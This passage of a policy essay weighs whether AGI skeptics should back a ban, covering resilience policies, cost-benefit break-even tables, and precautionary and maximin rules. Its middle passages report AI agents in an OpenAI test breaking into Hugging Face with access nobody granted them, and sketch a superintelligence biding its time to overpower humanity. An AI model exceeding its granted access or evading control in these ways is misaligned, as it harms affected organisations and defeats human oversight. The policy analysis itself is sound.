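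"AI as Normal Technology" favors investing in resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, over restricting AI models. In one example, a criminal uses AI to write a phishing email that tricks someone into giving up a password. The model can't tell whether a persuasive email is for marketing or fraud, so restricting it would either block honest users or fail to stop criminals. Better email filters, safer browsers and staff training work whether or not AI wrote the email. For bioweapons, the paper favors restricting access to dangerous materials and equipment, which also works against terrorists who have never used AI.

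They call most of their proposals "no regret" policies because they expect these policies to help however AI develops. Examples include early warning systems, whistleblower protection, compulsory accident reports and more technical experts in government. But they concede that some of their other proposals, such as encouraging companies to release open models and dividing authority among several regulators, could make a superintelligence harder to control. A skeptic who doesn't want policy to depend on whether AGI is possible can leave those out.

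The Hugging Face attack is some evidence in favour of resilience. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alarm. Better defences at a company like Hugging Face would help against any attacker, human or not.

The attack also weakens one of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments, because OpenAI's agents gained access that nobody had given them. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that an AI acting against its developer's intentions would cause a catastrophe, because they think nobody would give it access to anything important until it had proved reliable in lesser jobs.

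Narayanan and Kapoor would also object to judging a ban by the probability of AGI, as the break-even rule does. Insurers can price car accidents from records of past ones, but nobody has such records for AGI, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that these estimates are poor, but a government still has to judge the risk. If it adopts only policies that help whether or not AGI is possible, it has in effect decided that the additional danger from AGI doesn't justify further measures. That decision is reckless unless AGI is extremely unlikely.

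Their follow-up, the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), argues that a restriction needs an especially good justification if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A ban on AGI is meant to act before harm occurs, and a broad one would also burden weather forecasters and hospitals, which aren't responsible for that harm. But a legislature could pass it in the normal way.

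The essay gives the example of a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995. The first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions online. The version that eventually passed applies only to people who knowingly help someone commit a crime, so it leaves most chemistry websites alone.

Resilience is hard to put into practice, as Kapoor and Narayanan admit, because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. They call the American government's record so far "underwhelming". Schools, hospitals and power grids remain badly defended. A skeptic who opposes a ban because resilience would be better should check whether anyone is paying for it.

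Advocates of a stop object that resilience depends on people getting a second chance. Defenders improve their filters and patches after they see an attack, but a superintelligence able to overpower humanity might wait until it was sure to win. Resilience could limit the harm from agents like those in OpenAI's test but still prevent almost none of the loss these advocates fear most.

Some people who expect AI to be far from normal still reach the opposite conclusion from the ban's advocates. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a LessWrong post, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's premise but says their policies may be right, because defenders mustn't slow down while their adversaries speed up.

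### Dropping AGI as a research goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want AI researchers to stop treating AGI as their guiding goal, but they don't propose a law against pursuing it. They recommend that the field choose many specific goals, involve more disciplines and affected communities in choosing them, and spread computing power more evenly across those goals. For researchers who insist on one overall aim, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest supporting and benefiting human beings.

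"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" warns of a "goal lottery", in which a goal can win because of money or luck when it has little scientific or social merit. Its example is OpenAI's definition of AGI, which measures success by economically valuable work. The paper also warns of "generality debt", which builds up when developers promise a tool that can do anything and put off deciding what it is for. A hospital can count the errors of a program that spots dangerous drug combinations, but a claim that a program will work in any environment is much harder to test.

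If AGI is impossible, this is probably the cheapest of the four options, and it might save money. It needs no inspectors, and anyone can still work on AGI. Public funders could start by asking applicants to name a specific problem and say how they will measure success. Some useful general research might lose its funding, but a funder can correct that more easily than a legislature can amend a treaty.

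If AGI is possible, changing the field's goals would do little to protect people. The paper itself says that companies have an advantage in setting the field's direction because they own most of the computing power. Companies needn't follow academics' advice, and they can change how they talk about the goal without changing their work. According to Common Dreams, Meta's Alexandr Wang used the same post to announce that superintelligence was arriving and to urge the industry to question the assumption that it is inevitable.

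Stop advocates would add that a company could build AGI without aiming to, by gradually improving a commercial product. They might also quote a footnote in which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that strong agreement on a single goal may be crucial for collective action, as in the climate crisis. Advocates think preventing superintelligence is another such case.

A government could combine several of the four options. Rules on testing and most resilience measures are compatible with one another and with a ban. Licensing is harder to combine with Narayanan and Kapoor's approach, because they count licences for building powerful AI as nonproliferation.

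### Terms to ask for before supporting a ban

A skeptic may still support a ban, perhaps because she thinks these options leave too much risk, or because the ban is the only bill with a chance of passing. She can make her support conditional on the ban's advocates saying where they would stop, a question Kapoor and Narayanan suggest asking people who want extraordinary measures. For example, would they restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, require approval for every new release, or limit researchers' freedom to move between countries? If they can't answer, she should expect their demands to grow.

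She could ask for the law to cite reasons other than AGI's nearness, such as the Hugging Face break-in and developers' failure to contain their own agents, and to leave out executives' forecasts. This would reduce the hype that the law spreads. It could also weaken the law's protection, because judges often interpret a statute in light of its stated purpose. If the text mentions only break-ins, a regulator may struggle to stop a system that looks dangerous in some other way. The bill might also lose supporters who back it only because they think superintelligence is close.

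A narrow trigger, such as a test for a specific dangerous ability or a very high limit on training runs, would probably reduce the burden on her the most, because it reduces both the loss of research and the need for surveillance. But she would have less warning, and a smaller training run that the law doesn't cover might still produce a dangerous system. Advocates of a stop are likely to resist this term more than the others.

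A sunset date would limit how long a pointless ban lasts if its exit condition is impossible to meet. But companies could keep their chips and staff ready until the ban ends, then start a large training run the next day. Other countries may be less willing to accept limits that could soon lapse in the country proposing them. Each renewal vote would also give campaigners and executives a reason to publish new predictions about AGI, so the skeptic might see less research lost and less money spent on enforcement, but more hype.

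An exemption for specialized work would protect medical software, weather models and much of the science that a broad ban might discourage. It should apply automatically unless a regulator objects within a fixed time, so that a small laboratory doesn't need approval from an international council. But companies could describe general systems as collections of specialized ones. Some specialized systems, such as programs that design better AI chips or find cheaper training methods, could also bring AGI closer. The exemption could exclude work on AI itself, but then it wouldn't help researchers who specialize in making models more reliable.

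Someone who is sure that AGI is impossible can ask for all four terms, because she thinks the protection they remove is worthless. Someone who doubts only that language models will lead to AGI has to be more careful, because a law triggered only by large language models would miss the methods she thinks are more likely to produce it.

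## Add up the costs and compare them with the benefit

Each of these terms changes both the ban's cost and the protection it provides, so a skeptic has to weigh one against the other. Nobody has measured either for an AGI ban, so the following example uses invented numbers only to show how the calculation works.

### Three bans and three skeptics

Let *L*, the loss from AGI, be 100,000 units. The first ban is a declaration, meaning a law that prohibits AGI but sets up no inspections. The second is a cap on the computing power used to train a model. The third is a research ban, which restricts whole topics and sends inspectors to enforce the restrictions.

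| Ban | Cost | Share of the loss prevented | Loss prevented if AGI is possible | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | 1 | 0.1% | 100 | 1% |
| Compute cap | 100 | 20% | 20,000 | 0.5% |
| Research ban | 1,000 | 50% | 50,000 | 2% |

The declaration is the cheapest ban, but the cap is better value. The cap costs 100 times as much and prevents 200 times as much of the loss, so it breaks even at half the probability the declaration needs.

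Three skeptics might give *p* different values. One is certain that AGI is impossible, so her *p* is zero. Another accepts a proof that AGI is impossible but allows for a mistake in it, and puts *p* at 0.7%. The third doubts that present methods will lead to AGI, has modest hopes for other methods, and puts *p* at 5%.

They can also consider a rule on present harms, such as a law that makes companies isolate dangerous tests and pay for any break-ins by their AI agents. Suppose this rule is worth 40 units after its costs, whether or not AGI is possible, and would also prevent 2% of the loss from AGI. The next table gives the expected benefit of each option minus its cost. For the second skeptic, for example, the cap prevents an expected loss of 0.007 × 20,000 = 140 units and costs 100, so she is 40 units better off.

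| Option | *p* = 0 | *p* = 0.7% | *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | −1 | −0.3 | +4 |
| Compute cap | −100 | +40 | +900 |
| Research ban | −1,000 | −650 | +1,500 |
| Rule on present harms | +40 | +54 | +140 |

The rule on present harms is the best choice for the first two skeptics. For the third, the cap and the research ban are both much better than that rule.

The second skeptic's choice is close. If she raised her estimate of the chance of AGI from 0.7% to 0.8%, a difference nobody can detect, the cap would beat the rule by 60 to 56. She may not have to choose between them. Even if the cap would prevent everything the rule prevents, adding it to the rule prevents another 18% of the loss, which is worth 126 units to her and costs 100. So she should prefer the rule alone only if legislators will pass just one of the two.

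The break-even probabilities show only when each ban is better than doing nothing, so the third skeptic should also compare the bans with each other. The research ban is better than doing nothing above 2%, but it costs 900 more than the cap and prevents another 30,000 units of loss, so it is better than the cap only above 3%. At 2.5%, the research ban would leave her 250 better off, and the cap would leave her 400 better off.

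### Changing the inputs

Someone who expects AGI to cause something like a severe war rather than human extinction might make *L* ten times smaller. Every ban's break-even probability then rises tenfold, to 10% for the declaration, 5% for the cap and 20% for the research ban. The third skeptic would break even on the cap and lose 750 units on the research ban. All three skeptics would do best with the rule on present harms.

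A ban's costs can also depend on whether AGI is possible. Hype does more damage if AGI is impossible, while the benefits of a safe AGI, such as new medicines, are lost only if AGI is possible. The simple break-even rule subtracts those benefits from *L*, but it is clearer to let *L* count only the harms and give the ban two costs: *C*₀ if AGI is impossible and *C*₁ if it is possible. Supporting the ban then pays when:

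*p* × (*rL* − *C*₁) > (1 − *p*) × *C*₀

Suppose the cap costs 100 in either case and would also block 5,000 units of benefit from a safe AGI. Then *C*₀ is 100 and *C*₁ is 5,100, and the break-even probability rises from 0.5% to about 0.67%. The second skeptic still supports the cap, but its expected net benefit is only 5 units. If the cap would block 20,000 units of benefit, equal to the harm it prevents, no value of *p* makes the cap worthwhile.

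A skeptic who counted the 5,000 in both cases would get a break-even probability of 25.5%. That is far too high, because the 5,000 represents the loss of medicines that AGI would have produced, and a ban causes no such loss if AGI is impossible.

### When the ban pays for itself

The calculation so far assumes that the ban does no good if AGI is impossible. Many skeptics would dispute that, because they think the largest training runs waste electricity and strengthen companies they distrust. Suppose one of them values the electricity saved under the cap, and the other harm avoided, at 150 units. The premium, which is the ban's net cost if AGI is impossible, is then 100 − 150 = −50. The cap leaves her 50 units better off even at *p* = 0, more than the 40 she would get from the rule on present harms.

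This is a good reason to support a cap, but the cap isn't insurance against AGI for her, because she would support it even if somebody proved that AGI was impossible. She and the stop advocates want the same law for different reasons, so they may disagree later about when to repeal it.

She should check whether the cap would save as much electricity as she expects. A limit on training doesn't stop companies from using the same chips to run models they already have. In his Persuasion essay, Jerry Kaplan points out that data centres can also process shopping orders, stream films or mine bitcoin, and he expects many of those now under construction to do such work. If they do, the cap may save little electricity. A law that directly limited data centres' energy use might save more, and it wouldn't need a definition of AGI.

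### Common errors in the sum

The original argument counts only the lost AGI as a cost. In the example, this puts the cap's cost to the first skeptic at zero instead of 100 units. Kaplan, by contrast, argues that slowing AI development could block tools people need. The AI that helps someone design a deadly virus could also help others develop a vaccine against it. He also thinks self-driving vehicles could prevent 80 to 90% of the toll from road accidents, which kill more than a million people a year.

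These losses would be enormous if a ban caused them. But MIRI's draft treaty lets its agency exempt self-driving vehicles, and most other proposals would not restrict them. A skeptic should count only the part of a benefit that the particular ban would delay or prevent.

Another mistake is to combine the cost of a declaration with the protection of a treaty. If a ban cost 1 unit and prevented half the loss, its break-even probability would be 1 in 50,000, a thousand times lower than the research ban's. The mistake is easy to miss when a campaign asks people to sign a short statement but describes the safety that a strict treaty would bring. MIRI, at least, doesn't propose a low-cost ban. Scher and colleagues consider whether a less costly plan would work, and reply that theirs is meant to "actually prevent" superintelligence, which they think requires global enforcement.

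Advocates may also assume that the ban works perfectly, which in the example would reduce the cap's break-even probability from 0.5% to 0.1%. Scher and colleagues are more cautious about their own plan. They say a pause of, say, five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. In their second Knight Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting access to powerful AI may gain only a few months, because rival states can match the leading models quickly and open models are close behind. They are concerned more with misuse than with loss of control, but fast copying would weaken a national ban on AGI too.

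A temporary ban might increase the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a company that pauses without learning anything about safety. If the company's computing power stays the same, the pause only adds risk, because the company spends longer with a system that is already dangerous. If its computing power keeps growing during the pause, it passes the later milestones faster afterwards, which leaves less time for something to go wrong at each one and can reduce the total risk. In the model's worked case, a pause that begins before month 12.8 reduces the risk and a later one raises it.

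The paper adds that a rapid catch-up could be dangerous if the hazard grows faster than the speed of development. It cites a warning from the AI Futures Project that computing power left unused under an international agreement could lead to a very fast takeoff once the agreement ends. But the model covers a pause with no safety research, and advocates of a ban want to use the time for that research. The model gives a skeptic reason to doubt that the cap would prevent 20% of the loss, but not to assume that the cap would do harm. For the second skeptic, the cap only has to prevent about 14% of the loss to be worth its cost.

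Skeptics sometimes count one cost twice. For example, one might count the research that the cap prevented and then the products that research would have led to, though most of its value was in those products. If that doubled the cap's cost to 200, the second skeptic's gain of 40 would become a loss of 60.

Distraction can lead to a subtler version of this mistake. Suppose the cap would use up the time legislators need for the rule on present harms. The second skeptic should then compare the cap's 40 units with the rule's 54 and choose the rule. If she first subtracts 54 from 40 and then compares the resulting −14 with 54, she has counted the loss of the rule twice.

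### Real estimates of what safety is worth

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) estimates how much spending is justified, based on what people pay to reduce ordinary risks of death. On that basis, avoiding a 1% risk of dying is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger from AI is spread over two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to remove it could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases Jones models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight.

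A skeptic can adapt this to her own beliefs. Suppose the second skeptic, who puts *p* at 0.7%, thinks AGI would have a 10% chance of killing everyone. Her risk of dying from it is 0.07%, and eliminating that risk is worth $7,000 to her. A cap that prevented a fifth of the risk would be worth $1,400, or $70 a year for 20 years. Across the United States, that comes to about $24 billion a year. A cap that stopped companies from training new general-purpose models could easily cost more, while one set well above today's models might cost much less.

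*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives even larger figures. It estimates how much risk a planner who wants the best for everyone would accept for the wealth transformative AI might bring. If the AI could cause extinction as soon as it took over, the planner would accept only a risk below 0.28%. If nobody could halt AI development, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to remove the danger, even at the low risk of about 1% that the paper attributes to Yann LeCun. These figures assume that transformative AI arrives, so a skeptic would need to adjust them for her doubt that it will.

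Neither estimate depends on counting the billions of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes, and that appeals to the far future would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. But unlike a ban, funding for safety research can grow or shrink each year and doesn't stop anyone from training a model.

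Jones told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that he couldn't say exactly how much should be spent, only that it was "way bigger" than current spending. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, a comment on an early version of Jones's paper, Lashkari (2023) noted that the underlying quantities are hugely uncertain but urged economists not to abandon important problems for lack of data.

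### Should anyone use these probabilities at all?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they think governments should ignore such calculations. They argue that forecasters can only guess the odds, because AI has no past cases to count and no reliable theory for calculating them, as astronomers have for asteroid strikes.

They cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median "superforecaster" gave 0.38%. Superforecasters are people with a strong record on other questions. If the 100,000 units in the example stood for extinction, the cap would lead to a net loss of 24 units using the superforecasters' estimate and a net gain of 500 using the experts' estimate.

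A good track record doesn't settle whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters. The first always gives the true probability, and the second does the same except that it never goes below 1%. Showing that the first is better would take on the order of a hundred million predictions or a trillion, depending on which of the two most common scoring methods you use. In the worked example, the cap breaks even at 0.5%, so the second forecaster would always support it, even when the true probability is too low to justify it.

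*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, a reply from a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that stated probabilities let people see who makes accurate predictions about AI. That works for predictions about the next few years, which Narayanan and Kapoor also consider useful, but nobody can check a forecast of extinction this way. A commenter on their essay made the better objection that if the risk is so hard to estimate, it's also hard to be confident, as they are, that restricting AI development would increase it.

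The legal scholar Daniel Farber says cost-benefit analysis works when experts can estimate probabilities with reasonable confidence, which is often impossible for unprecedented events such as runaway AI. But he warns that leaving catastrophes out can seriously skew the analysis. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* similarly objects to treating some dangers as "speculative" and then giving them less attention.

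To use the break-even rule, a skeptic only has to decide whether her probability is above or below the break-even point. Someone who is sure that *p* is under 0.1% can reject all three bans in the example, and someone who is sure it's over 5% can support any of them. The rule is least useful to people in between, who probably need advice most.

The costs are uncertain too. In their first Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that even the direction of some policies' effects is unclear, and that nobody knows how to quantify a restriction on freedom that people could reasonably reject. A skeptic who shares the second worry can rule out bans that restrict freedom too much, without quantifying the restriction, and then compare the costs and benefits of the rest.

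### What a precautionary rule would say

Precautionary rules are meant to work without reliable probabilities. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, one motive for them is that governments have often ignored early warnings until serious damage was done. The best-known wording is in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, which states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage.

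Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that this principle now applies beyond the environment and obliges states to address the possibility that AI will cause human extinction. The principle covers dangers whose existence scientists dispute, so a skeptic can't rule out applying it just by pointing out that experts disagree.

The weaker version of the principle lets a government restrict something before the evidence is conclusive. Druzin and colleagues cite World Trade Organization rulings that allow governments to rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. By analogy, a government would be allowed, but not required, to restrict AI even if most researchers were skeptics.

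The stronger version reverses the burden of proof, as Tegmark's safety standards would. Druzin and colleagues think reversing the burden is logical for AI, because developers have most of the relevant information, but concede that it doesn't yet have enough international support. In a 2010 case about pulp mills, the International Court of Justice said that a precautionary approach doesn't necessarily reverse the burden.

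In the Rio Declaration, a "cost-effective" measure is the cheapest way to reach a goal. Its benefits don't have to exceed its costs. If the goal is to prevent at least 20% of the loss in the example, the cap is the cost-effective measure. If the goal is 50%, only the research ban achieves it, at ten times the cost. Skeptics and stop advocates disagree mostly about which goal to choose, which the principle doesn't specify.

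A simpler precautionary rule, called maximin, is to choose the option with the least bad worst case. In the example, the worst case is that AGI is possible and someone builds it. People would then lose 100,000 units with no law, 97,960 with the rule on present harms, 80,100 with the cap and 51,000 with the research ban. The research ban is therefore the maximin choice, and would remain so if its cost rose from 1,000 units to 30,000.

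Cass Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls this "a terrible idea" for regulation in general because it is likely to reduce people's well-being. He finds it attractive only in certain conditions, such as when the worst case is bad and likely enough for ordinary cost-benefit analysis to support action anyway, or when regulators can't assign probabilities at all. *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* argues that the second condition does occur and may apply to AI. According to Druzin and colleagues, Sunstein favours a large margin of safety against catastrophes of this kind but still wants regulators to use the least costly means.

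Other ways of deciding under uncertainty lead to different choices. Suppose a skeptic can say only that *p* is between 0.1% and 5%, and can choose just one option. If she wants a law that does some good across the whole range, as Narayanan and Kapoor would advise, she should choose the rule on present harms, which is worth between 42 and 140 units. If she wants to limit how far she could fall short of the best choice, she should choose the cap. At any *p* in the range, the cap is at most 600 units worse than the best option, compared with 992 for the research ban and 1,360 for the rule on present harms.

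She can't easily satisfy every sensible principle at once. The philosopher Martin Peterson showed that some precise versions of the precautionary principle conflict with other criteria for good decisions. Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends this result to cases where nobody can assign probabilities, which is where the principle's defenders expected it to work best.

Anyone using maximin must also decide which outcomes are possible enough to count. Someone who considers AGI strictly impossible would exclude it, and maximin would then favour the rule on present harms. Someone who includes AGI because she can't completely rule it out must also include remote disasters that the ban could cause, as with Pascal's mugging. If a strike on a suspected data centre could start a nuclear war as bad as AGI, the research ban no longer has the least bad worst case.
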